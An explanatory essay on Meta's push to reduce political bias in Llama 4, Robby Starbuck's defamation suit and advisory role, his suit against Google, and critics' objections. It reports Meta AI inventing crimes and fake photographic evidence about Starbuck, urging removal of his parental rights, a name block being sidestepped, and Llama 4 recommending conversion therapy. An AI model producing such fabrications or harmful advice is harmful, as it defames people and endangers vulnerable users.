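# Meta's effort to remove left-leaning bias from Llama, and Robby Starbuck's role as adviser

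## The Llama 4 release, Starbuck's lawsuit and the settlement

Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, develops Llama, a family of large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to generate their own. On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 in two downloadable versions, Scout and Maverick, and said it wanted to remove a leftward political lean from its models. On 8 August 2025 the company settled a defamation suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, over a series of false statements its chatbot, Meta AI, had generated about him. Under the settlement Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI.

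With the Llama 4 release in April, Meta announced work on how its models handle debated political questions. Starbuck sued over a separate issue, a chatbot's false statement that he had been at a riot. The settlement in August gave him a part in the work Meta had announced.

Llama is a set of models that people outside Meta can download and build into their own products. Meta AI is Meta's own chatbot, which runs on Llama and is available through WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram and the web. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in May 2025 that a billion people used it each month, though Duffy points out in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that it is unclear how Meta counts them. A change to Llama can alter Meta AI's answers, but Meta can also change the chatbot alone, using instructions or filters that leave the model as it was. It apparently did so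 in Starbuck's case.

### How a developer can shift a model's political answers

In Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), Vaibhav Srivastav of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, describes three points at which a developer can do this. The earliest is the choice of training data, when the developer decides which texts to include and how much weight to give each source. If one side of a dispute takes up far more of the text than the other, the model will tend to reproduce that side's views.

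In post-training, the next stage, the developer trains the model to give some kinds of answer rather than others, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge sample answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those they preferred. The resulting model depends on whether the judges reward answers that lay out two positions or answers that follow expert consensus.

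The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A developer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, but it gives only crude control over the model's behavior. Axios recalled that when Meta and Google tried to counteract bias this way, their image generators produced Black founding fathers and racially diverse Nazi soldiers.

According to Srivastav, the public knows little about what goes into post-training, but users can sometimes trick a model into revealing its system prompt. Outsiders might therefore be able to detect an adviser's changes to the system prompt, but probably not changes to the training.

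### From the Harley-Davidson campaign to the lawsuit

Starbuck directed music videos in Hollywood before he turned to online campaigns against corporate diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. He targeted brands with many conservative customers, such as Harley-Davidson, Tractor Supply and John Deere, and also attacked company support for Pride marches and for efforts to slow climate change. Duffy reported that Starbuck claimed credit in some cases when companies scaled back such programmes. When he sued Meta, he was a visiting fellow at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, according to The Daily Signal.

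Starbuck's dispute with Meta grew out of the Harley-Davidson campaign. In remarks quoted by Parvini (2025) in *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*, he said a dealership unhappy with him had posted a screenshot from Meta AI to attack him. *Starbuck v Meta*, the complaint his lawyers Russell, Gellar and Baughman (2025) filed to open the case, is the fullest account of what followed. It gives only one party's account and was never tested at trial, though Meta later publicly apologised for the chatbot's answers.

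A screenshot posted on X on 5 August 2024 showed a response from Meta AI, then running on Llama 3.1, that placed Starbuck at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and linked him to the QAnon conspiracy theory. Starbuck was at home in Tennessee on the day of the riot and had never used Meta AI. When he questioned it himself, it falsely claimed that he had been arrested for a misdemeanour over the riot, had ties to white nationalism and had spoken at rallies held by the far-right figure Nick Fuentes.

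He also asked the chatbot what a company should do when its AI spreads false and harmful information about someone. Its list included an apology, a retraction, an investigation, new safeguards and restitution. That same day, Starbuck put these demands to Zuckerberg and other executives on X, and his lawyers sent a demand letter to Meta's chief legal officer. The lawyers argued that Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, did not protect Meta because its own system had written the statements. Four days later, they received an email from a Facebook support address that treated the matter as an ordinary complaint about a user's post and advised them to contact whoever had posted it.

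Meanwhile, Meta's outside counsel, Michelle Visser, wrote that the company was investigating. On 23 August she told Starbuck's lawyer by telephone that Meta had made "enhancements" to prevent inaccurate answers about him, that other AI tools had given similar answers, and that Meta considered the matter closed. Starbuck's lawyers disputed the claim about other tools by quoting answers from ChatGPT and Grok that cleared him. But those answers mention Meta AI's error, so they cannot show what either tool produced before the error became known.

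In December 2024 Meta AI again falsely placed Starbuck at the riot, in replies to a relative and a colleague, and invented photographs and video as evidence. By April 2025 the text version of the chatbot returned only "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now" to questions that named him. Starbuck easily got around the block by asking who had changed DEI policy at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. Meta AI supplied his name, and its next answer repeated the claim about the riot. That month the voice version also generated false claims that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct and promoted Holocaust denial. Its reply to a question about his children included a recommendation that the authorities consider removing his parental rights.

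His lawyers inferred that Meta had left the falsehoods in its training data, but the repetition does not establish this. A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up and presents as fact. It need not appear in the training data, and the same associations can produce it repeatedly. The episode does show that blocking a name in one version of a chatbot does not fix the fault elsewhere.

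Starbuck sued in Delaware Superior Court on 29 April 2025. The suit had a single count, defamation per se, which covers statements damaging on their face, such as a false accusation of crime. It rested on six occasions between August 2024 and April 2025 when Meta AI gave other people false accounts of his part in the riot or of criminal charges. He sought damages that his lawyers estimated at more than $5 million, plus punitive damages and an order to stop Meta AI from repeating the statements. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. To prove this, his lawyers argued that Meta had been warned. They counted seven warnings in August 2024, and all six occasions came after the first warning.

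Political bias was only a small part of the case. In *Starbuck v Meta*, Starbuck's lawyers listed five things he had originally hoped to obtain from the company: a simple way to report false information about a person, an examination of why the AI hallucinates, a public acknowledgement of the problem and its remedy, a correction that did not erase him from the chatbot, and a bipartisan system of checks on the training data, open to independent review. The checks were meant to prevent the data from producing more falsehoods about one political side than the other, whereas the aim Meta had announced with Llama 4 concerned the treatment of contested issues. The lawyers also quoted some plainly political answers, including advice to employers to pass Starbuck over for candidates with "more inclusive values", but did not include these among the statements they sued over.

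A Meta spokesperson replied that the company had already released updates to its models and would release more. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer and a former official in George W. Bush's White House, went further on X. Parvini reported that he called the situation "unacceptable", apologised for the results and conceded that Meta's fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. Starbuck had already said in *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025), a press release from his lawyers at Dhillon Law Group, that to end the dispute Meta would have to commit to long-term changes that protected everyone from defamation by AI.

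### What the settlement provides

The settlement came a little over three months after the suit, and the month after President Trump signed an order that barred the federal government from buying AI with partisan bias. The terms are publicly known from remarks to the press and from a joint statement by Starbuck and Kaplan, which appears in Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. The two sides declared the matter resolved to their "mutual satisfaction". They credited Meta with "tremendous strides" on accuracy and bias since it began engaging with Starbuck, and pledged to work together "in the coming months" on political bias and hallucinations. Fox Business described Starbuck as a consultant who would work with Meta's Product Policy team.

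Meta declined to comment on any financial terms, whether it was paying Starbuck for his advice or whether it had other such advisers, according to Duffy. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Libertarian Guide's *AI Libel Suit by Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Against Meta Settles*, reported that Starbuck would not say in a television interview whether Meta had paid him as part of the settlement. The joint statement sets no end date for the arrangement and does not specify whether he may see training data, system prompts or unreleased models, or whether Meta has to act on his advice. On this evidence, he was an adviser with no known authority over any model.

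Starbuck's own description suggests that he worked on training. He told Fox Business that what he and Meta did to improve AI training could become an industry standard, and that he was intent on "the highest quality training materials". If he did work on training, he worked on the part of the process that outsiders are least able to inspect.

Llama 4 came out 24 days before Starbuck sued and four months before the settlement, so the settlement cannot explain the aim Meta announced in April or how the models behaved at release. Earlier influence is harder to rule out. Starbuck had been complaining to Meta since August 2024, and on 4 April 2025, the day before the release, a Meta policy official named Henry Rogers messaged him to ask for help in amplifying changes in corporate policy. The joint statement also gives no starting date for the "strides" it mentions. But in the complaint, more than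 three weeks after the release, his lawyers wrote that Meta had shown no interest in working with him in good faith, which is hard to reconcile with his having had any part in Llama 4.

### The role in late 2026 and Kaplan's departure

It is not publicly known whether Starbuck still advises Meta. The phrase "in the coming months" and a post in which he promised to say more "after we complete our work" both suggest a limited engagement. Neither he nor Meta appears to have published any results since, or to have announced that the role had ended or been renewed. A Bloomberg report of July 2026, carried by Claims Journal as *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), mentions the Meta case only to note that he later dropped it. The arrangement may have lapsed in 2025 or may continue in private.

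Joel Kaplan, the executive who made the joint statement with Starbuck, is leaving Meta. On 20 October 2026 Allen (2026), in *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief*, reported that Kaplan would stay through the midterm elections and into 2027 for a transition. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the departure the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Policy Chief To Leave After 15 Years*. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president and vice chairman, will take on external affairs, and C.J. Mahoney, its chief legal officer and a former Trump trade official, will take on policy. Allen does not mention Starbuck, and nothing public connects him with the departure. Meta has also released newer models under the name Muse, so any advice Starbuck still gives may no longer concern Llama.

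### Starbuck's suit against Google

Starbuck sued Google in Delaware Superior Court on 22 October 2025, eleven weeks after he settled with Meta, again on one count of defamation per se. In the complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), his lawyers accused the company of spreading "radioactive lies" about him for nearly two years. The suit is based on 22 AI outputs from August to October 2025. They include invented accusations of rape, invented criminal convictions and, on four days, the same false claim about the Capitol riot that Meta AI had produced. Answers from 2023 by Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, serve only as background, although Claims Journal described the suit as one about Bard.

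This time political bias is central to the argument. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagree with politically, and he offers the admission as evidence of actual malice. He also cites a figure, generated by the AI, of 2,843,917 users who had received false statements about him. Google objected that he was asking the court to treat the AI as a habitual liar and then to believe its figure. It also argued that manipulative prompts had produced the admission of bias.

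On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Delaware sets a low bar at this stage. Success need only be possible, not probable, and the judge had to draw reasonable inferences in Starbuck's favour. Adams called the theory of a confessing chatbot "sensational" but would not rule out, before any evidence was in, that an AI tool could examine its own design and report on it accurately. A chatbot's account of its own programming is as open to hallucination as the answers Starbuck is suing over, so his side will need evidence from inside Google to support it.

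Google also argued that its warnings about accuracy defeated the claim, citing *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that OpenAI had won. Adams replied that the Georgia court had ruled only after the parties had exchanged evidence, including evidence of which warnings users saw. Google does not contend that the 22 outputs are true. For this motion, it also accepted that an AI's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that question. The case now moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. It was still pending in mid-September 2026, when *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discussed the suit's theory of malice.

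## The case made by Meta and Starbuck

Meta argued for changing Llama in a few paragraphs near the end of *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the post that announced the new models. The company wrote that all leading language models "historically have leaned left when it comes to debated political and social topics" because of the types of training data available on the internet. It wanted Llama to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue", to respond to different viewpoints without passing judgment, and not to favour some views over others. Starbuck asked for much the same thing, but he started from the harm that false statements had done to him.

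### The argument, premise by premise

Meta called the leftward lean "well-known" without citing research, though examples were easy to find. Fox Business reported that ChatGPT had refused requests to praise Donald Trump but accepted requests to praise Kamala Harris or Joe Biden. Only the name differs between such requests, so it is hard to explain the refusal by anything except the politician. But this is one kind of request to one model, and a claim about all leading models needs many more such comparisons.

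Meta can explain the bias without accusing anyone. The company trained Llama 4 on more than 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than any staff could read, so the model can pick up a slant that no engineer chose. Leaving the model alone would then preserve a slant that came from what people happen to publish online. This is probably Meta's best answer to the charge that retraining is itself political interference.

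Outsiders cannot check the explanation. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades AI developers on disclosure, Meta lists its sources as publicly available data, licensed data and information from its own products, including public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta AI. Meta's answer does not include the proportions of these sources or any information about the political make-up of the text.

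Training data is also a poor explanation for refusals. Web pages seldom show a chatbot refusing a request, and developers mostly teach models to refuse in post-training. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes earlier approaches that handled specific scenarios one by one, for instance by training models to refuse or to redirect people to a trusted source. So where Llama 3.3 refused political questions, Meta's own training probably contributed.

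The rest of the argument is about fairness to users. People of every political view use Meta AI through apps they already have. Someone who wants a letter in favour of stricter immigration rules deserves a competent draft as much as someone who wants to argue the opposite. Scale strengthens the argument. A reader who dislikes a newspaper's politics can buy another one, but a slant in a widely used chatbot reaches everyone who consults it, in answers nobody else sees. If the lean is real, unintended and unfair to many users, and training can reduce it, Meta has good reason to do so.

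Meta's goal conflates two kinds of fairness. A model can present both sides when someone asks about an issue, or it can help each user argue their own side. A tweet against gun control is one-sided, but a model that writes one on request still treats people fairly if it would write an equally good tweet for gun control.

### Meta's three results

As evidence of progress, Meta compared Llama 4 with Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, on three measures.

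| Measure | What it counts | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Prompts on debated topics that the model declines to answer | 7% | Below 2% |
| Unequal refusals | Cases in which the model answers one side's request and refuses the other side's matching request | Not given | Below 1% |
| Strong political lean | Answers that strongly favour one political side | Not given | Half of Llama 3.3's rate, and comparable to Grok's |

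Meta published no formal definitions, so the definitions here are the natural reading of its brief descriptions. Elon Musk's company xAI makes the Grok model.

A hypothetical example shows how the two refusal measures differ. A tester writes two prompts on each of 100 debated topics, one from each side, such as requests for speeches for and against stricter gun laws. Suppose the model refuses four prompts, each on a different topic and all from the same side. The refusal rate is 4 in 200, or 2%, but the model has treated the two sides unequally on 4 of the 100 topics, or 4%. If it had instead refused both prompts on two topics, the refusal rate would still be 2%, but the rate of unequal refusals would be zero.

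In a test built this way, the rate of unequal refusals can be at most twice the refusal rate, because every unequal topic includes one refusal. At Llama 3.3's refusal rate of 7%, the maximum is 14%, and at 2% it is 4%. A developer can therefore lower the rate of unequal refusals by making the model answer more often, even if the remaining refusals all affect the same side. A model that refused 0.4% of prompts, all from conservatives, would score 0.8%, below Meta's 1%. Meta called Llama 4 "dramatically more balanced" in what it refuses, but without Llama 3.3's rate of unequal refusals, nobody can tell how much of the change comes from better balance and how much from fewer refusals.

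Suppose the model in the example answers all 200 prompts, so both refusal measures fall to zero. On 30 of the topics, however, it writes a rousing speech for one side and a weak one for the other, with a rebuttal at the end. The model is plainly biased, but only a measure of what it writes would detect this.

Meta's third measure is meant to do this, but the company disclosed less about it than about the others. It did not publish the prompts or the rates before and after retraining, so "half" could mean a fall from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. It also did not say which way the strongly slanted answers leaned. A model that leaned left on 20 topics and, after retraining, leaned right on 10 would also have halved its rate.

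The rate also depends on the threshold for "strong". Training could turn many strongly slanted answers into mildly slanted ones, which would lower the rate even though the answers still favoured the same side. Meta also did not say whether people or a model graded the answers. The announcement describes using Llama models as judges to pick out training examples that were too easy, so an automated grader is plausible here. If Meta used one, and it was trained on text similar to Llama's, it might have graded left-leaning answers as neutral.

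The comparison with Grok adds little, because Meta did not name the Grok version or give its rate. Matching Grok would be evidence of neutrality only if Grok were neutral. Meta also did not say whether it tested Scout or Maverick, or which system prompt it used. The prompt matters for the refusal figures, because the one Meta recommends for Llama 4 tells the model not to refuse political requests.

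Meta conceded that it had "more work to do" and promised to reduce the rate of strong political lean further. It kept this aim after Llama 4. In April 2026 the company wrote that it had tested Muse Spark, the model that now runs Meta AI, against "policies to ensure ideological balance". It described the model as "at the frontier in avoiding ideological bias", but the announcement contained no figures on bias.

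### The suggested system prompt

Meta's technical guide for developers, *Llama 4*, includes a recommended system prompt. Meta presents the prompt as a basic template to adapt, useful for reducing "preachy" language and false refusals, in which the model declines requests it should have answered.

Several of the prompt's instructions concern tone. The model must "never lecture people to be nicer or more inclusive". It must avoid phrases that imply "moral superiority or a sense of authority", such as "it's important to" and "it's unethical to". It doesn't have to stay respectful if the user asks for something rude. The ban on lecturing is politically uneven, because appeals to be more inclusive come mostly from the left and the prompt has no matching ban on lectures about, say, patriotism or family values.

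Other instructions on refusals allow the model to write an essay or a tweet from whatever perspective the user asks for. The prompt's behavioural rules end with "do not refuse political prompts" and add that the model can help users express their opinion. If the model follows these instructions consistently, they should reduce unequal refusals, because it would answer requests from both sides.

These instructions do not ensure balanced content. The prompt does not require a model to present both sides of an issue, put equal effort into each or be accurate. Asked whether the government should raise the minimum wage, a model could obey every instruction by answering in a relaxed, friendly voice without the forbidden phrases, yet give four arguments for a rise and none against. The list of forbidden phrases might even do some harm, because it includes "it's worth noting", which often introduces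 a fact that weighs against the rest of an answer.

The independent developer Simon Willison quoted these instructions on the day of the release. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison (2025) remarked that system prompts like this one sometimes reveal behavioural problems that remained after training. On that reading, Llama 4 still tended to preach and to refuse some political requests, and Meta used the prompt to address what training had not fixed. This fits a refusal rate that was low but not zero.

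### Starbuck's case

Starbuck began with the harm a false statement can do to a person. In the complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), his lawyers argued that organisations increasingly use AI to compile information about people, so one chatbot's error can affect many decisions. They pointed to Resolver, a risk intelligence company that serves more than 1,000 organisations and published a report on Starbuck two months after the false statements appeared. They also wrote that several insurers had refused him home and car cover without explanation. The lawyers believed that Resolver and the insurers had relied on Meta AI, but offered no direct evidence.

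Starbuck expected the same to happen to others if nobody fixed the problem. He said "people will be denied mortgages, lose custody, or lose work" because others believed an AI's lies, according to O'Neil (2025), in *Robby Starbuck Paints a Horrifying Picture of What Americans Will Suffer*. This harm doesn't depend on the victim's politics, and his lawyers wrote that Meta's conduct could harm any American "regardless of her political affiliation". They raised politics when they requested bipartisan checks on training data. If slanted data did produce more falsehoods about conservatives, false statements about individuals would result from bias as well as carelessness.

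Starbuck also applied the argument to elections. "While I'm the target today, a candidate you like could be the next target," he wrote on X, in a post quoted by Parvini, adding that lies from Meta's AI "could flip votes that decide the election". After the settlement he told CNBC that the problem could cause trouble "across the entire industry when it comes to elections", The Verge Today reported. According to Dataconomy, he did not want a future with AI "putting the thumb on the scale". The danger is plausible, since a false criminal charge in the last days of a close race could spread before anyone corrected it, but he did not point to an election that a chatbot had changed.

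Starbuck told Fox Business that as an adviser he would act "as a voice for conservatives to ensure that we're always treated fairly by AI", and that he wanted a product "that's fair to everyone". These aims are compatible if AI models lean left, because the models then treat conservatives unfairly, and an adviser who speaks for conservatives pushes the models towards the middle. But an advocate for one side has no obvious reason to stop there. The bipartisan checks he originally asked for would have balanced his influence, and neither he nor Meta has named a liberal adviser with a similar role.

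### Factual error and political lean

A hallucination and a political lean are different faults. Anyone can check a hallucination, such as the claim that Starbuck was at the Capitol riot, against the facts. A lean is a pattern across many answers, and it can exist even if every sentence is true. A model might describe the costs of a tax cut accurately but never mention the benefits. Another might invent crimes for left-wing and right-wing figures equally often, which would defame them but show no political lean.

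The statements Starbuck sued over are plain errors, but it is harder to say whether a political lean helped produce them. They have a political pattern, since the chatbot tied a conservative activist to a riot by Trump supporters and to the far right. A model that associates conservative activists with the 6 January riot may rely on that association when it lacks facts about one of them. It could have learned the association from hostile writing about conservatives or from accurate reporting on who took part in the riot. To check for a lean, a tester would have to ask the same questions about many conservative and liberal activists of similar prominence and compare how often the model invented misconduct. The complaint contains no such comparison.

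Some of the false claims AI models generate about conservatives have no political content. Starbuck alleges in his suit against Google that its AI falsely accused him of shooting a man in the leg, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*.

Meta AI's judgments of Starbuck are better evidence of a lean. It advised employers against him, and the voice version said that the authorities "should assess whether his ideology harms his children". In these answers the chatbot condemned him for his views. But he had prompted them with leading questions, asking what it would recommend in light of what it had just told him, including false claims that he had pleaded guilty to a crime and promoted Holocaust denial. A model that took those claims as true might have given the same warnings about a left-wing activist with the same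 invented record. His case therefore proves that the chatbot made factual errors and gives some reason to suspect a lean.

The two faults also need different remedies. Meta's three measures cover refusals and slanted answers on public issues, so a model could score perfectly on all of them and still falsely place Starbuck at the Capitol. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Parvini that stopping AI from hallucinating is "an honestly difficult problem". Meta's attempt to deal with it in Starbuck's case worked against the company's aim of reducing refusals. On 11 April 2025, six days after Meta had announced fewer refusals on political topics, the text version of Meta AI was refusing to answer questions about Starbuck, a prominent political activist.

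### Support from outside

The White House is the most powerful backer of the general aim. President Trump's July 2025 order on federal purchases of AI gave developers who sell to the government a commercial reason to reduce political bias. However, the order does not endorse Meta's method. According to Duffy, it requires developers to put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, whereas Meta promised to articulate both sides. The two standards may lead to the same answer on a question of values, but they can conflict when one side has its facts wrong.

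Fox Business reported that OpenAI has also worked to reduce bias in its models, so Meta is not the only developer to treat political bias as a fault to correct. Starbuck's narrower complaint, about false statements, has some support among legal scholars. Grimmelmann saw "no fundamental reason why" courts could not hold AI companies liable for defamation, and thought a blanket disclaimer would not be enough to protect them. The same reasoning would apply to a liberal whom a chatbot had defamed.

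## Objections from researchers and civil rights groups

In the weeks after the Llama 4 release, critics questioned Meta's motive for the plan, its pride in fewer refusals, and its focus on political lean over other kinds of bias. They also warned of false balance, which means presenting two claims as equally credible when the evidence strongly favours one. Starbuck's appointment in August drew further criticism, most of it about Starbuck himself.

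### Motive

Alex Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the social harms of AI. Hanna told Axios that Meta's move was "a pretty blatant ideological play to effectively make overtures to the Trump administration". This is a claim about Meta's intentions, and the best public evidence on it is the order of events.

The events before the release support Hanna's view. On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office, Meta dropped its fact-checking partners in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. Zuckerberg said the aim was "restoring free expression". A week later, the Meta civil rights advisory group (2025) wrote to him in protest. Meta had convened the group's twelve organisations for years to advise it on marginalised communities, but did not consult them about the new rules, which let users call people mentally ill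 or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. The group argued that harassment would drive its targets off the platforms and so reduce free expression.

Duffy reported that in the same month Meta made Kaplan its policy chief and put Dana White, a Trump ally who runs the fighting league UFC, on its board. At the end of January, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts after the Capitol riot. It released Llama 4 nine weeks later. The announcement compared the model with Grok, whose owner, Musk, was then working for Trump.

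The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* supports the charge less well. Trump signed it on 23 July 2025, more than three months after the April release, so Meta cannot have been complying with it then. But Trump had already called for AI systems free of ideological bias in an order of 23 January on American leadership in AI. The July order came 16 days before the Starbuck settlement and may have made an adviser on political bias more attractive to Meta. Meta also had another reason to settle, because Kaplan had already apologised publicly for the chatbot's answers.

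Meta continued to court the administration. It paid Bill McGinley, the former top lawyer at Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, $120,000 to lobby in the second half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Hires Former DOGE, Trump Election Lawyer as Lobbyist* (2026). The filings mention technology companies and trade but not chatbot bias.

In 2026, though, Meta also spent money on Democrats. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* describes two new political committees, one aimed at Republicans and the other at Democrats. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reported that Meta had taken back $25 million of the $65 million by October. That autumn Meta hired or promoted former aides to the Democrats Jim Clyburn and John Kerry, along with veterans of Trump's administration and 2024 campaign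 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta hires bipartisan political team*). *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections* (Hoffman, 2026) pointed out that Kaplan announced his departure just before a projected Democratic wave in the midterms. Even so, Rudl (2026), in *Die neuen Powerplayer bei Meta*, described the new leadership as very well connected to the Trump administration and expected it to help Meta push through its plans for AI infrastructure.

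Because Meta recruits from both parties, it looks more like a company protecting its business than one converted to conservatism. This is still compatible with Hanna's charge, because a company can make an overture without conviction. Better evidence would be whether Meta keeps its aim for Llama's successors once Democrats hold more power. Its April 2026 statement on "ideological balance" doesn't help settle the question, because Trump was still in office.

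Meta told Fox Business that reducing political bias in its AI was a longstanding goal. Even if the timing was political, Meta may have been correcting a real leftward lean in its models. Its motive matters more to whether its figures can be trusted, because outsiders cannot check them and Meta, with something to gain in Washington, had a reason to choose measures that made its models look good.

### Refusals

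Jesse Dodge, a senior researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, criticized Meta for promoting the fact that Llama 4 refused far fewer political prompts than Llama 3.3. He told Axios that refusals "are an important part of building a model" that many people can use, and that he didn't know why Meta would advertise fewer refusals.

Axios printed no examples from Dodge of political prompts that a model should refuse, but two would be a request for a leaflet that gives a rival party's voters the wrong polling date and a request for invented quotations from a candidate. Meta's suggested system prompt includes an instruction not to refuse political prompts, with no exception for requests like these, although the model's training might still lead it to decline them.

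In Meta's defence, its refusal rate covers debated political and social topics, where many refusals are mistakes. If a tester gave each model 1,000 political prompts, and Llama 3.3 refused 70 and Llama 4 fewer than 20, Llama 4 would answer more than 50 additional prompts. Those could all be requests for ordinary speeches, which would be a clear gain, or all requests for disinformation, and the refusal rate would be the same. To answer Dodge, Meta would have to sort the prompts by whether they deserved an answer and publish a rate for each group.

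Refusals can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. *Build for Everyone*, a June 2026 report by the LGBTQ advocacy organisation GLAAD, cites a 2024 article by the journalist Sophia Chen on safety filters that had removed a disproportionate amount of LGBTQ content. A model that avoids controversial subjects may refuse to answer a gay teenager's question about coming out. Critics of Meta therefore also have some reason to want fewer refusals, provided the answers are accurate.

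### Priorities

The technology news site 404 Media objected to Meta's choice of which bias to address. Its article *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* contrasts the company's worry about left-leaning answers with "mountains of research" on AI systems that discriminate by race, gender and nationality. Such discrimination can do more harm, which supports the objection. A slanted essay about taxes may irritate its reader, but a biased model that screens job applications can keep people from getting jobs, and they may never find out why.

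Some of that research concerns Meta's own models. GLAAD cites a 2024 UNESCO study in which Llama 2 generated negative content about gay people in about 70% of instances, compared with about 60% for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One sentence in the study read "The gay person was regarded as a freak". Llama 2 is two generations older than Llama 4, so the figure cannot be assumed to hold for the newer model. GLAAD accepts that such findings come from older models, but argues that developers disclose so little about training that outsiders cannot tell whether the problem has been fixed. Meta's announcement of Llama 4 gave figures on political bias but none on discrimination.

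A developer can work on both political bias and bias by race or gender, however, and leaving one out of an announcement doesn't prove neglect. Research on race or gender also doesn't show that models have no political lean. The two harms can overlap, since Meta AI's advice to employers against hiring Starbuck was a political judgment about who should get a job.

The objection is stronger where correcting one kind of bias counts as an example of the other. The July executive order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI. Its definition, quoted in PinkNews' *Meta appoints notorious anti-LGBTQ+ conspiracy theorist Robby Starbuck as AI bias advisor*, includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and the concept of unconscious bias. A developer might retrain a model that makes every nurse in its stories a woman and every surgeon a man,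 so that their genders vary. Researchers on discrimination would say this corrected a stereotype, but an official applying the order might call it manipulation. The order doesn't regulate private products, but a developer that sells the same model to government and private customers has to decide whether to make the change for all of them.

### GLAAD's test of Llama 4

GLAAD's evidence of false balance is about conversion therapy, the attempt to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. All major American medical and mental health organisations have condemned the practice, and a United Nations expert has said it can amount to torture.

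Jenni Olson, who runs GLAAD's social media safety programme, told Hendrix (2026) in *GLAAD Maps Where AI Fails LGBTQ People and How to Fix It* that the organisation saw Meta's promise to have Llama 4 present both sides as "a bit of a red flag". She said its staff tested the model in April 2025 by asking for help with "unwanted same-sex attraction". Both promoters of conversion therapy and people struggling with their sexuality use this phrase.

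The first answer described conversion therapy as harmful, told the user that it was okay to be LGBT, and suggested good sources of help such as the Trevor Project, a suicide prevention charity for young LGBTQ people. The second and third answers pointed to conversion therapy and to an "ex-gay" organisation. Olson gave the wording from memory, but GLAAD published it with a screenshot: "If you're looking for specific therapeutic approaches, some individuals explore: Conversion therapy." In a social media post that month, GLAAD wrote that the model had also recommended several providers. The Advocate's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy* reproduces the post.

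Gay Express' *Meta Under Fire After AI Recommends 'Conversion Therapy'* (2025) reports that the model's answer included a warning that many professionals "criticise this approach due to potential harm". That wording suggests professional opinion is divided, but the profession's main organisations have all rejected the practice. GLAAD told Axios that this kind of "both-sidesism" "legitimizes harmful falsehoods". The answer also conflicted with Meta's rules for its platforms, which prohibit content that promotes conversion therapy.

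The test shows that Llama 4 could give a dangerous answer to a prompt that a vulnerable person might well type, but it gives little indication of how often this happened. GLAAD mentioned "a series of tests" but did not report the number of prompts or the failure rate, and Olson described only three answers. If those were three independent tries of one prompt, two failures would give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 99% for the true failure rate.

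The staff's attempts may not have been independent. Olson does not say whether they repeated the same words in new conversations or followed up in the same one. Model output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Follow-up questions would suggest a different fault, that the model gave way when a user seemed dissatisfied with its first reply.

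The cause is also uncertain. GLAAD linked the answers to Meta's new aim, but published no comparison with Llama 3.3 or another company's model. An older model might have done the same, because promoters of conversion therapy have written a great deal online using this exact phrase. The sound first answer shows that Meta had not simply trained Llama 4 to treat the practice as an open question. A fair test would run the same prompts many times on both versions of Llama, with the same settings, and count the answers that recommend conversion therapy.

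When asked about the model in the summer of 2026, Olson said, "We don't know if it still is" promoting the practice. Meta AI now runs on Muse Spark, so a new test of the chatbot would not show whether Llama 4 promotes the practice, but anyone who has downloaded Llama 4 can test it directly.

### Disputes over values and settled facts

Meta promised to articulate both sides of "a contentious issue" without giving a rule for recognising one. It could reply that it never had issues like conversion therapy in mind, but its promise doesn't clearly exclude them. A model learns from its training text how often people disagree about a claim, which is a poor guide because people may argue constantly about something the evidence refuted long ago.

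It helps to sort individual questions rather than whole topics, by asking whether people would still disagree if they accepted the same facts. Two people can agree on how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate and still disagree about whether to raise it, so a model should give both positions. Whether conversion therapy works or does harm is a factual question, and the model should state the medical findings plainly. Whether the law should forbid adults to seek it also involves values, since people weigh personal liberty against patient protection differently. A single answer can state the findings and then give both sides of the legal question. Experts disagree on some factual questions, including how minimum wages affect jobs, and on those the model should give the range of estimates.

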